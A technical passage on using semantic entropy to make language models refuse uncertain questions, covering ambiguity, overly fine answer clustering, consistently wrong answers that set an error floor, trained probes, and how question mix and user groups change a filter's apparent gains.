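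The effect was measured on three question sets, with an answer graded as right if it matched any accepted answer. With Qwen3 14B and semantic entropy alone, the prediction rejection ratio was 0.641 on TriviaQA, where most questions are unambiguous, and 0.421 on AmbigQA, which was built around ambiguous questions. It was only 0.086 on a small set of yes/no questions with conflicting evidence. The published accuracies imply that 82 of the 100 test questions in that set accepted both "yes" and "no", so disagreement on them could not indicate an error.

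Refusing an ambiguous question is not always a loss, because some of these questions are also harder to answer. On AmbigQA, Qwen3 14B answered 49.7% of the ambiguous questions correctly and 54.8% of the others, even though the ambiguous ones had more accepted answers.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues then gave the error predictor an estimate of how ambiguous each question was. The ratio rose from 0.641 to 0.761 on TriviaQA and from 0.421 to 0.508 on AmbigQA. They chose the settings on the same questions they used for these results, so the gains are probably somewhat too high. Ambiguity is also difficult to detect. Their detector's AUROC was about 0.62 on TriviaQA and 0.73 on AmbigQA. Without any estimate of ambiguity, a simpler score, the probability the model gives to its most likely sampled answer, did better than semantic entropy on both TriviaQA (0.738) and AmbigQA (0.483).

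Whether a refusal is needless depends partly on the grading rule. Staliūnaitė and colleagues accept an answer to any reasonable reading of a question, so refusing the Pac-Man question can discard a right answer. Goloburda and colleagues count every direct answer to an underspecified question as wrong, so refusing one is always correct. An operator has to decide which rule fits the users before judging the filter.

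### Clusters that are too fine

Disagreement can also come from the clustering, as when the two-way entailment rule separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" in the television service example. If 8 of 15 samples give the date and 7 give the year, the DSE is 0.30006, so the question is refused at a threshold of 0.3 even though every sample is right. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) makes the general point that right answers can entail or refine one another without being paraphrases, and that semantic entropy treats this variety as uncertainty.

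A looser rule would merge such answers. Farquhar and colleagues used one in their experiment on biographies, counting two answers as the same if they did not contradict each other and at least one entailed the other. *Clustered Self-Assessment* (2026) also merges compatible answers before giving the model the clusters as multiple-choice options. Its confidence score is the probability the model gives to an option, and merging stops compatible answers from splitting that probability.

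Looser rules can hide contradictions, however. "1998" is compatible with both "1 October 1998" and "5 May 1998", but the two dates contradict each other. If the algorithm compares new answers only with the first member of a cluster and that member is "1998", it puts all three together and the entropy is zero. If the first sample is a full date, the other date starts a new cluster, so the filter's decision depends on the order of the samples. Where the operator controls the question's wording, asking for the year avoids the problem without loosening the rule.

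## Why agreement does not show that an answer is right

Although contradictions among samples show that at least one is wrong, samples can also agree on a wrong answer. If 15 samples share one meaning, the entropy is zero whether that meaning is right or wrong, because the formula uses only the sizes of the clusters. A confidently wrong answer passes the filter because the model repeats the same error across its samples, which keeps the entropy low. In the radiology study, GPT-4o gave the wrong answer "Noncontrast MRI" to one question consistently enough to pass even the stricter threshold. Wienholt and colleagues call such errors a "significant residual risk".

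Samples can agree on a wrong answer because they all come from one model, so a common error in its training data can affect every sample. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, adds other causes, such as a tendency to choose the option in a particular position on multiple-choice questions. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, point out that a model's probabilities are only relative. They always sum to 100%, so one answer can take almost all of the total because the model has no competing answer, however little its training data covered the subject.

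### The error floor in a worked example

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 50 of them it gives the right answer every time, and on 15 it gives the same wrong answer every time. On the other 35, its sampled answers have several different meanings, and its low-temperature answer is right on 7. Its accuracy over all 100 questions is 57%.

An entropy filter is most accurate when it refuses all 35 scattered questions. The model answers 50 of the remaining 65 correctly, so retained accuracy is 76.9%. A stricter threshold cannot raise this, because those 65 questions all have an entropy of zero. This leaves an error floor of 23.1%, the lowest error rate the filter can reach without refusing every question. The floor depends only on the questions the model answers consistently, so sorting the scattered ones better would not lower it.

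Now suppose that the model gives consistent wrong answers to 10 of the scattered questions, including 2 it previously got right. Full accuracy falls by 2 points, to 55%, but retained accuracy falls by 10, to 66.7%. The system now gives 25 wrong answers instead of 15.

| | Starting point | 10 scattered questions become consistently wrong | 10 scattered questions become consistently right |
|---|---|---|---|
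| Consistent and right | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| Consistent and wrong | 15 | 25 | 15 |
| Scattered, right | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Scattered, wrong | 28 | 20 | 20 |
| Full accuracy | 57% | 55% | 65% |
| Coverage | 65% | 75% | 75% |
| Retained accuracy | 76.9% | 66.7% | 80.0% |
| AUROC | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.75 |

The last row counts a tie as half a success and assumes that entropy does not separate right from wrong answers among the scattered questions. An AUROC of 0.76 is close to the average that Farquhar and colleagues measured, yet nearly a quarter of the answers that pass this filter are wrong.

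Greater consistency can also help, as in the last column. Retained accuracy rises above the original 76.9% if the model is right on more than 76.9% of the newly consistent questions, and falls if it is right on fewer.

### How often consistent answers are wrong

Ma and colleagues tested two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and ERNIE-21B-A3B, on TriviaQA and on a set of short factual questions in Chinese. Their figures imply that when all the samples formed one cluster, Qwen's answer was wrong on 44% of the Chinese questions and 25% of the TriviaQA questions, and ERNIE's was wrong on 23% and 14%. These are the lowest error rates an entropy filter could reach for each model and question set.

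Ding found an even higher error rate on harder questions. The data came from 53 students in a graduate computer science course, who each drew 50 answers per question from OpenAI models. One question set was GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions with four options. Each entry in the data is one student's run on one question. In 77% of the GPT-4.1 entries for this set, at least 80% of the samples gave the same answer. That answer was wrong in 48% of these high-agreement entries. A rule that accepts answers with at least 80% agreement (12 of 15 samples) would therefore have been wrong about half the time here.

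GPT-4.1 mini reached 80% agreement in fewer entries (62%) and was wrong in 36% of those. Its majority answer was right about as often overall (52%, against 48% for GPT-4.1). The larger model was therefore more consistent but not more accurate, much as in the second column of the worked example. The students wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions, so Ding repeated the comparison with fixed versions on 48 questions. Both models were right on 48% of them, but GPT-4.1 reached 80% agreement on 81% and the mini model on 63%. Forty-eight questions are too few to establish how much worse agreement predicts correctness in the larger model.

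GPT-4.1 mini reached 80% agreement in 59% of entries whether or not the students asked it to reason step by step. Reasoning reduced the share of these entries with wrong answers from 39% to 28%.

TruthfulQA asks questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions, which models can also learn from text. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy on these questions. Average entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, so it was usually close to zero for both. The experiment used five samples at a temperature of 0.7, which gives answers less chance to differ than ten or fifteen samples at temperature 1. But Farquhar and colleagues had already excluded learned misconceptions from the errors their method is meant to detect, so a low score on this test is expected.

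A model can also be consistently wrong on a question it is able to answer, as *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) documents. *HACK* (2025) finds that Mistral models make more high-certainty errors when the sampling temperature falls from 1 to 0.5. An operator who lowers the temperature to get steadier samples will therefore hide some of the errors the filter is supposed to find.

### Questions tied at zero entropy

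A filter must refuse questions in some order, but entropy cannot rank questions that all score zero. In the worked example, 65% of the questions score zero, so no threshold gives 40% coverage. An operator who can accept only 40% coverage could pick 40 of every 65 zero-entropy questions at random, but the expected accuracy would stay at 76.9%. On a risk–coverage curve, which plots the error rate among answered questions against coverage, any points below 65% coverage would depend on an arbitrary order, such as the order of the questions in the file.

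With 15 samples, the smallest DSE above zero is 0.106 in base 10, which occurs when the samples split 14–1. All thresholds from zero to just below 0.106 therefore accept the same questions.

Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, met this problem when they compared filters at equal coverage. Their method fine-tunes five versions of a model and commits to an answer only if the lowest probability any version gives it is higher than the highest probability any version gives to a rival. On CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, their system based on Gemma 2 9B answered 47.6% of 250 questions. They found no entropy threshold with the same coverage, because semantic entropy from 16 samples was zero on most questions.

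They then replaced or altered the passages so that they no longer supported an answer. Their method answered only 3.6% of the questions, while the entropy filter, set to the lowest coverage it could reach, still answered most of them. The comparison isn't quite even, since they drew the samples for semantic entropy at temperature 0.8 from a model without the fine-tuning. But it does show that ties at the lowest entropy can leave an operator with no usable strict setting.

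Drawing more samples helps distinguish questions on which the model occasionally gives a different answer from those on which it never does. If a model gives a rival answer 5% of the time, 15 samples will all agree 46% of the time, but 50 samples will all agree only 8% of the time. However, drawing 50 samples takes more than three times as much compute as drawing 15, and it does not help detect an error the model makes every time.

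Another approach is to add a score that does not depend on disagreement. Ma and colleagues compute one from logits, the raw values a model calculates for each token before converting them to probabilities. On questions where all samples agreed, entropy has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 because every question gets the same value. Their score reached between 0.59 and 0.67, which is better than chance but still weak. Many providers of commercial models do not release logits, and Ma and colleagues caution that ordinary training does not fix the scale of logits, so they measure uncertainty only indirectly.

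A second model can also serve as a check. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) combines the entropy of one model's answers with how much they differ from other models' answers. This combination outperformed single-model methods across a range of models and datasets. The method is weaker when the models share training data or biases. Ding found signs of such sharing in a small exploratory comparison, where GPT and Claude models in the two smaller of three size classes chose the same wrong option more often than chance would explain. Agreement between two companies' models is therefore better evidence than agreement within one model, but weaker evidence than two independent opinions would be.

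### Adding a trained probe

In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues studied how confidently wrong answers affect a filter and whether a trained error detector can compensate. They took 1,000 questions from each of three sets: TriviaQA, the biomedical set BioASQ, and MedicalQA, which turns multiple-choice medical exam questions into open ones. They tested four open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and computed DSE from ten sampled answers per question for each model.

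Their detector is a probe, a simple statistical model (logistic regression) that uses the language model's internal activations just before it answers to estimate the chance that the answer will be right. They trained it on graded answers to 70% of the questions. A second logistic regression combined the probe's estimate with the entropy. They set thresholds on another 15% of the questions and tested on the last 15%, or 150 questions per set.

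On TriviaQA, the AUROC of entropy varied by model, from 0.752 for Gemma 3 4B to 0.884 for Llama 3.2 3B. For Qwen3 4B, a large share of the questions had an entropy at or near zero, some with right answers and some with wrong ones. The probe's scores varied within this group and often rated the wrong answers as riskier. The probe alone reached an AUROC of 0.888 for Qwen, against 0.844 for entropy.

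| AUROC | TriviaQA: entropy | TriviaQA: combined | BioASQ: entropy | BioASQ: combined | MedicalQA: entropy | MedicalQA: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.863 | 0.737 | 0.702 | 0.688 | 0.666 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.910 | 0.717 | 0.722 | 0.648 | 0.681 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.785 | 0.777 | 0.761 | 0.701 | 0.789 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.796 | 0.811 | 0.791 | 0.772 | 0.628 |
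| Average | 0.826 | 0.839 | 0.760 | 0.744 | 0.702 | 0.691 |

Phillips and colleagues conclude that adding the probe generally improves on entropy. That is mostly true for two other entropy-based scores they tested, which do not need extra samples at the time of use. But when the probe was added to semantic entropy itself, the combined score had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy alone in only 5 of the 12 pairings of model and question set, and its average was higher only on TriviaQA. With 150 test questions per set, most of the differences in either direction could be due to chance.

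The error floor is clearest for Ministral on BioASQ. Entropy had an AUROC of 0.811 there, its best on that set, but no threshold brought the error rate among answered questions down to 15% except at negligible coverage. Adding the probe lowered the floor. AUROC can be good even when the floor is high because it averages over all pairs of right and wrong answers, including the many pairs in which the wrong answer was easy to spot. Whether an operator can meet a strict error target depends on the few wrong answers that look most certain.

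Phillips and colleagues measure this with the target calibration error. For each target error rate between 5% and 30%, they choose the loosest threshold that meets the target on a separate set of questions, then apply it to the test questions. The target calibration error is the gap between the actual error rate and the target, averaged over all the targets. Adding the probe reduced the average gap over the four models from 8.4 to 5.3 points on TriviaQA, but increased it from 10.9 to 15.6 points on BioASQ and from 41.1 to 49.4 on MedicalQA.

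Part of the very large gap on MedicalQA comes from how Phillips and colleagues score a system that refuses every question at all the targets. They give it the model's unfiltered error rate, although it makes no errors. The models answered only 17% to 23% of the MedicalQA questions correctly, so some of them could rarely meet any target. Phillips and colleagues name MedicalQA as the main exception to their conclusion and suggest that low accuracy makes the probe harder to calibrate.

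They also acknowledge that they tested only short answers and small models, and that larger models may fail differently. The probe needs graded examples and access to a model's internal activations, which rules it out for most commercial models. An operator who has both could reasonably try a probe, but should check that it improves on entropy for their own questions.

### Categories in which filtering lowered accuracy

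In the radiology study, accuracy usually rose after filtering, within each category of question as well as overall. The eight categories, two models and two thresholds give 32 cases. Compared with answering every question, accuracy was higher in 27 cases, unchanged in 3 and lower in 2. The table shows the two cases where it fell, with two others for comparison.

| Right answers / questions answered | All questions | DSE at most 0.6 | DSE at most 0.3 |
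|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, abnormality | 16/125 (12.8%) | 12/75 (16.0%) | 3/31 (9.7%) |
| GPT-4o, abnormality | 17/125 (13.6%) | 9/27 (33.3%) | 4/11 (36.4%) |
| GPT-4o, CT | 21/60 (35.0%) | 11/29 (37.9%) | 1/5 (20.0%) |
| GPT-4o, MR | 17/60 (28.3%) | 13/34 (38.2%) | 3/10 (30.0%) |

In the three cases with 31, 10 and 5 questions left, accuracy rose at the looser threshold and then fell at the stricter one. Confidently wrong answers would produce this pattern, because a strict filter removes right answers given with a little disagreement and keeps wrong ones given with none. But the counts are too small to establish that this caused the fall. A random choice of 31 of GPT-4.1's 125 abnormality questions would include 3 or fewer right answers about 40% of the time. For GPT-4o on CT scans, a random choice of 5 of the 60 questions would include at most one right answer about 42% of the time.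 These two results are also the worst of 32, and a few low results are likely among so many small groups.

GPT-4.1 answered 31 abnormality questions with low entropy and got 28 of them wrong. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on such questions runs from about 3% to 25%, so even at the top of the range, three in four answers would be wrong. The strict filter therefore did not make GPT-4.1 reliable at finding abnormalities, though the data cannot show whether it made the model worse.

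The two models had almost the same full accuracy on abnormality questions, with 17 and 16 right answers, but the filter let through far more wrong answers from GPT-4.1. At a threshold of 0.6 it let through 18 wrong answers from GPT-4o and 63 from GPT-4.1, and at 0.3 it let through 7 and 28. GPT-4.1, the newer model, repeated its errors more consistently. Some of the difference could come from the clustering, because each model sorted its own samples and GPT-4.1 may have merged answers more readily. An operator who switched from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 and kept the same threshold would have given users more than three times as many wrong answers about abnormalities, and could not have predicted this from full accuracy.

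### Whether post-training makes answers more uniform

Developers turn a base model into an assistant through post-training, which includes imitating example answers and learning from preferences or rewards. Several experiments show that post-training makes answers more uniform, but the effect varies greatly between models.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied the versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 that its developers published after each stage of training. They drew 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning. The ordinary assistant kept 34% of the base model's diversity, and the reasoning version kept 38%. Versions trained only with rewards, without first imitating examples, kept 93%.

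Some of this loss is an improvement. On school mathematics problems, the base model was right 56% of the time on a single attempt and the reasoning version 93%, so many scattered wrong answers had become consistent right ones, as in the last column of the worked example. To separate this improvement from the rest of the loss, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among only the right outputs. On a set of programming tasks, 38% of the loss remained, so most of it came from removing wrong outputs. On a test of following instructions, 83% remained. The answers did become more alike, but the study did not test a filter, so the results don't show how many shared errors a filter would miss.

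*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) measured how often ten sampled answers to a TruthfulQA question formed a single cluster. For Qwen3-14B, this happened on 1.0% of questions with the base model and 28.5% after post-training. The share was much lower for other post-trained models, at 5.5% for Llama 3.2 3B and 1.0% for Mistral 7B. The figures also depend heavily on the clustering method. On the full set of 790 questions, Liu's main method, which grouped answers by shared pairs of words, produced a single cluster for 40% of questions, compared with 79% for a method based on numerical representations of meaning. Some of the change after post-training may therefore be in wording rather than meaning.

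The two papers also differ on which stage of training reduces diversity. In the model series Liu examined, the share of single-cluster questions rose from zero to 1.5% after imitation of examples and to 4.0% after training on preferences. In the Olmo reasoning model, imitation alone removed 62% of the base model's diversity. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the training examples, which came from only two other models. The ordinary assistant learned from a wider range of sources and lost less diversity during imitation and more during preference training. A threshold that suits one assistant may therefore fail on another built from the same base model.

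Nakkiran and colleagues suggest why post-training can break the link between agreement and accuracy. Suppose a base model puts 70% of its probability on its leading answer, on questions where that answer is right 60% of the time. Lowering that probability would improve its predictions of text, which is what its training rewards, so training should remove the gap wherever the correction is easy to learn. Post-training instead rewards things such as a right final answer or a response that people prefer, and a model can score well on these even as its probabilities stop matching its accuracy. They prove parts of this argument, and experiments support its predictions.

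If this explanation is right, training could restore the link between agreement and correctness. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes sampling a group of answers to each question and rewarding both right answers and agreement that tracks correctness, so that other samples support right answers but not wrong ones. This addresses the cause of the error floor, but only people who can train the model can use it.

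## How much of the gain comes from an easier set of questions

On the radiology study's VQA-Med questions, GPT-4o answered 59.0% correctly overall and 79.0% correctly when DSE was at most 0.3. A quarter of the questions ask what abnormality an image shows, and GPT-4o rarely answers these correctly. The filter removes nearly all of them, so the remaining questions are much easier on average. This change in the mix can explain about half to two-thirds of the 20-point rise, depending on how the calculation is done.

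### Three kinds of gain

A system's accuracy on the questions it answers can rise for three reasons. It may get questions right that it used to get wrong. It may detect its errors better, so that among questions of the same kind, it refuses the ones it would have got wrong. Or it may refuse more questions of the hard kinds, which leaves an easier mix and raises accuracy even if the system can't tell right answers from wrong ones within any kind.

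Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, give a formula that separates better answers from the other two. If E is the error rate with no refusals and c is coverage, the error rate among answered questions is

E/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) · G_dis.

G_ans is the number of wrong answers the method corrects minus the number of right answers it spoils, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of refused questions that the original model would have got wrong. An entropy filter doesn't change any answers, so its G_ans is zero. For GPT-4o on VQA-Med, the original error rate E is 41%, the coverage c is 61%, and 141 of the 195 refused questions (72.3%) would have been wrong. The formula gives an error rate of 21.0% on the answered questions, which matches the accuracy of 79.0%.

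Zhang and colleagues used the formula to compare filtering with TruthRL, a method that trains a model both to answer and to abstain. They tested three models on three sets of factual questions and set each filter to match TruthRL's coverage. On average, the original model would have been wrong on 84.6% of the questions that a semantic-entropy filter refused and 84.3% of those that TruthRL refused. TruthRL's lower error rate therefore came from better answers, and its net corrections equaled 5.1% of the questions it answered. Training the models only for accuracy and adding a separate probe-based filter gave an average error rate 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's.

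G_dis can rise because the filter detects errors better or because it leaves an easier mix of questions. Refusing a wrong answer about an abnormality raises G_dis by the same amount whether the filter detected that particular error or refuses most abnormality questions anyway. Telling these apart requires results for each kind of question.

### Splitting the gain on VQA-Med

The tables that Wienholt and colleagues published give these results for GPT-4o at a threshold of 0.3.

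| Category | Right, of 125 | Unfiltered accuracy | Questions kept | Share of all kept | Right among kept | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of scan | 102 | 81.6% | 114 | 37.4% | 96 | 84.2% |
| Plane | 89 | 71.2% | 105 | 34.4% | 83 | 79.0% |
| Organ | 87 | 69.6% | 75 | 24.6% | 58 | 77.3% |
| Abnormality | 17 | 13.6% | 11 | 3.6% | 4 | 36.4% |
| All | 295 of 500 | 59.0% | 305 | 100% | 241 | 79.0% |

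To find the effect of the mix, hold each category's accuracy at its unfiltered level and change only the shares:

0.374 × 81.6 + 0.344 × 71.2 + 0.246 × 69.6 + 0.036 × 13.6 = 72.6%.

If the filter had kept the same number of questions from each category but chosen them at random, GPT-4o would have scored 72.6% on average. The easier mix of categories therefore accounts for 13.6 points of the 20.0-point gain. The other 6.4 points, from 72.6% to 79.0%, come from selection within categories, where the filter kept questions that GPT-4o was more likely to get right.

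The split depends on the weights. An equally valid calculation keeps the original mix, with a quarter of the questions in each category, and uses each category's retained accuracy. This gives an overall accuracy of 69.2%, which attributes 10.2 points of the gain to selection within categories and 9.8 to the change in mix. More than half of those 10.2 points come from the rise in abnormality accuracy from 13.6% to 36.4%, and the 36.4% is based on only 11 questions. One more or one fewer right answer among them would change the overall accuracy by 2.3 points. The calculation with unfiltered accuracies is more stable because it gives those 11 questions little weight.

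| Gain in points | Total | Mix, at unfiltered accuracies | Selection within categories | Mix, at retained accuracies | Selection, at the original mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-Med, GPT-4o, 0.6 | 13.2 | 11.1 | 2.1 | 7.6 | 5.6 |
| VQA-Med, GPT-4o, 0.3 | 20.0 | 13.6 | 6.4 | 9.8 | 10.2 |
| VQA-Med, GPT-4.1, 0.6 | 6.2 | 5.5 | 0.6 | 5.3 | 0.9 |
| VQA-Med, GPT-4.1, 0.3 | 12.9 | 11.2 | 1.8 | 12.1 | 0.9 |
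| RadDataset, GPT-4o, 0.3 | 14.3 | 2.2 | 12.1 | 4.8 | 9.5 |
| RadDataset, GPT-4.1, 0.3 | 10.8 | 0.0 | 10.8 | −0.4 | 11.2 |

For GPT-4.1 on VQA-Med, the choice of weights hardly matters. The easier mix explains nearly all of the gain either way.

RadDataset, which asks only for diagnoses, gives the opposite result. Its categories are image types, which differ less in difficulty, and GPT-4.1's gain comes entirely from selection within them. The 95% confidence interval for that gain is 5.9 to 16.0 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Semantic entropy can therefore detect errors among similar questions. GPT-4o's result also suggests this, but the filter kept only 29 questions.

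The split also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the questions. The share of the gain attributed to the mix can range from none, with a single category, to all of it, with a separate category for every question. RadDataset's radiographs may include both common fractures and rare tumours, and if they do, some of the selection within image types is also a shift towards easier cases. *When an LLM is apprehensive about its answers* (2025) found that entropy flags errors much better on questions that need little or no reasoning, and that its usefulness in a subject depends on which kinds of question the subject contains. The most useful categories for an operator are those it can recognise before the model answers, because it could refuse those questions without calculating entropy.

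### Refusing a whole category

The simplest such rule on VQA-Med is to refuse every abnormality question and answer everything else. It needs no repeated samples and no clustering.

| Rule | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, refuse abnormality questions | 278 | 97 | 75.0% | 74.1% |
| GPT-4o, DSE at most 0.6 | 283 | 109 | 78.4% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4o, DSE at most 0.3 | 241 | 64 | 61.0% | 79.0% |
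| GPT-4o, refuse abnormality questions and DSE above 0.3 | 237 | 57 | 58.8% | 80.6% |
| GPT-4.1, refuse abnormality questions | 300 | 75 | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4.1, DSE at most 0.3 | 284 | 89 | 74.6% | 76.1% |
| GPT-4.1, refuse abnormality questions and DSE above 0.3 | 281 | 61 | 68.4% | 82.2% |

For GPT-4o, the category rule performs about as well as the entropy filter at similar coverage. If an operator started from the 0.6 threshold and randomly refused questions with a DSE between 0.3 and 0.6 until coverage fell to 75%, accuracy would be about 73.3%, compared with 74.1% for the category rule. Unlike a rule based on one category, the entropy filter can also be made stricter.

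For GPT-4.1, the category rule is clearly better. At almost the same coverage as the 0.3 threshold, it gives 16 more right answers and 14 fewer wrong ones.

The comparison somewhat favours the rule, because the same results were used to choose the category and to measure the rule's accuracy. But both models answered about 13% of abnormality questions correctly and at least 69% of questions in every other category, so a small pilot with graded answers would very probably have identified the same category.

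With the abnormality questions already excluded, adding the entropy rule raises GPT-4o's accuracy on the other three categories from 74.1% to 80.6%. It does this by refusing 81 questions, 41 of which the model would have answered correctly. For GPT-4.1, accuracy rises from 80.0% to 82.2%, with 33 questions refused, 19 of which the model would have answered correctly. These gains of 6.5 and 2.2 points may be worthwhile where a wrong answer does much more harm than a refusal, but they are far smaller than the headline gains of 20.0 and 12.9 points.

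AUROC also depends on the mix of question categories. When each right GPT-4o answer on VQA-Med is paired with each wrong one, only 18% of the pairs come from the same category. In half of all pairs, the wrong answer is to a question about an abnormality and the right answer is not. A score that records only whether a question asks about an abnormality therefore reaches an AUROC of 0.73 for GPT-4o and 0.77 for GPT-4.1. Sorting the questions into the three entropy bands set by the two thresholds gives 0.78 and 0.72. Exact entropies would probably give somewhat higher figures. Even so, a good AUROC on such a mixed set is weak evidence that a score can detect errors among similar questions.

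Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, show that the mix of tasks can even reverse the order of two uncertainty scores. They reanalysed 11,019 answers from one 12-billion-parameter model on four tasks, using 35 uncertainty scores. In the held-out half of the data, one score beat the other on every task in 239 of the 595 pairs. For 66 of those 239 pairs, some mixture of the tasks gave the losing score the higher pooled AUROC. These reversals happen because a pooled AUROC also compares answers from different tasks, and a score's range may differ between tasks. Putting each score on a common scale across tasks removed all 66 reversals. Some reversals also depended on how the answers were graded, so the count of 66 is weak evidence of how common the problem is elsewhere.

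### The same filter for different users

Refusing hard kinds of question helps a user whose questions resemble the test set. Over the 500 VQA-Med questions, the filter at 0.3 cuts GPT-4o's wrong answers from 205 to 64. Of the 141 wrong answers it withholds, 101 are about abnormalities. A clinician is better off not seeing those wrong answers, whether or not the filter could distinguish them from right answers to similar questions.

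A user who asks only about abnormalities benefits much less from the filter. GPT-4o answers 11 of the 125 questions, 4 of them correctly. With so few answers, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy is wide, from about 11% to 69%. The filter prevents 101 wrong answers, but mainly by withholding almost all answers.

The table shows how the result would change with the share of abnormality questions, assuming the filter treated each category as it did in the study and the other three categories stayed equally common.

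| Share of abnormality questions | Full accuracy | Coverage | Retained accuracy | Gain in points | Right answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.1% | 78.4% | 80.6% | 6.5 | 63 |
| 25% (as in VQA-Med) | 59.0% | 61.0% | 79.0% | 20.0 | 48 |
| 50% | 43.9% | 43.6% | 76.1% | 32.3 | 33 |
| 75% | 28.7% | 26.2% | 69.5% | 40.7 | 18 |
| 100% | 13.6% | 8.8% | 36.4% | 22.8 | 3 |

The gain varies from 6.5 to 40.7 points, even though every row uses the same model and filter. It is largest when three-quarters of the questions are about abnormalities, where the system answers only 18 in 100 questions correctly.

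Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied such unequal effects in image and text classifiers that abstain when their confidence is low. On all five datasets, average accuracy rose as coverage fell, but the group with the lowest initial accuracy gained less than the others or lost accuracy. On MultiNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, halving coverage raised that group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. On CelebA, where the task was to identify hair colour in photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell.

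Jones and colleagues explain the fall in accuracy using the margin, which equals the model's confidence when it is right and the negative of that confidence when it is wrong. Suppose a group's margins follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Among answers given with confidence t, the odds of being right are then exp(2μt/σ²) to 1. If the model is right more than half the time on the group, μ is positive and the odds improve as confidence rises. If it is right less than half the time, μ is negative and its most confident answers are the least reliable. Jones and colleagues extend this result to a wide class of symmetric distributions. Semantic entropy does not always follow this pattern. GPT-4.1 was right on only 34.5% of RadDataset questions, yet its accuracy rose to 45.2% after filtering.

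To judge whether a filter treats a group unfairly, Jones and colleagues compare it with a reference that keeps the same total numbers of right and wrong answers but chooses them without regard to group. For GPT-4o at 0.3, this reference would keep about 14 right and 34 wrong answers to abnormality questions. The entropy filter keeps 4 right and 7 wrong, so it is no less accurate than the reference but answers far fewer of these questions. For GPT-4.1, the reference would keep about 14 right and 53 wrong answers, and the filter keeps 3 right and 28 wrong. The filter's accuracy is 10%, compared with 21% for the reference, but with only 31 answers the difference could be due to chance.

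Jones and colleagues found that the disparities shrank a lot when they trained models to do equally well on every group before any refusals. This training needs group labels. Changing the confidence score can also help, but the effect may not carry over to other data. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tested three image models on photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. With a threshold set for 80% coverage and one common score, the models answered for the least-covered group 13 to 22 percentage points less often than average. Another score cut this gap to between 4 and 6 points but raised the overall error rate by about 2 points. On a second dataset, the same change raised the error rate in the worst group by 5 to 7 points. Sahoo and colleagues point out that adding random noise to a score also evens out coverage, so an evaluator should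 check that a fairer score does better than noise and report both coverage and errors for each group.

### Harder questions or weaker detection

Comparisons between languages show how hard it can be to tell whether a lower AUROC comes from a harder mix of questions or from weaker error detection. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, Grimbly (2026) gave seven open-weight models the same multiple-choice questions in English and 16 African languages. The probability a model assigned to its answer had an AUROC of 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that accuracy matched, the gap almost disappeared, because confidence also works poorly on hard English questions. When Grimbly instead matched questions by their difficulty in English, 54% to 91% of the gap remained. But the models were still less accurate in the African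 languages at almost every difficulty level, so the remaining gap could come from weaker error detection or from questions that are harder in those languages.

A model could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions while keeping its error rate no higher than in English. With a score that ranked the same answers perfectly, it could have answered 50.8%.

Unequal coverage also affects questions the model can answer. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) compared English with 50 other languages on three systems that handle a request automatically when confidence is high enough. With one threshold, gpt-6-luna handled 59% of English requests, 36% of Swahili ones and 27% of Javanese ones. Even when a system answered an item correctly in both languages, it handled the English version 9 to 12 percentage points more often on average.

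An operator can set a separate threshold for each group, but this may greatly reduce coverage. Salem and colleagues chose thresholds intended to keep the error rate below 10%. When the proportions of easy and hard questions changed, the error rate with a single threshold exceeded 10% in up to 47% of trials. Thresholds required to meet the limit in every difficulty group did so in all 500 trials for two models on a set of science questions, but coverage fell from 84.9% to 47.8% for Qwen3-4B and from 69.5% to 47.5% for Llama 3.1 8B.

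### Majority votes and second attempts

Repeated samples can also improve the answers themselves. With a majority vote, often called self-consistency, the system gives the most common answer among its samples. It answers every question, so coverage stays at 100% and the mix of questions cannot change. Any rise in accuracy therefore comes from better answers.

A vote helps only when the right answer is the most common one. Suppose a model chooses between one right and one wrong answer. A majority of 15 samples is right 79% of the time if each sample is right 60% of the time, but only 21% of the time if each sample is right 40% of the time. The effect on a whole set of questions therefore depends on how often the right answer is the most common one. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on the 198 GPQA Diamond questions, and voting lowered the chance of a right answer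 on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. Using entropy to decide when to vote changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points compared with always voting over 64 samples.

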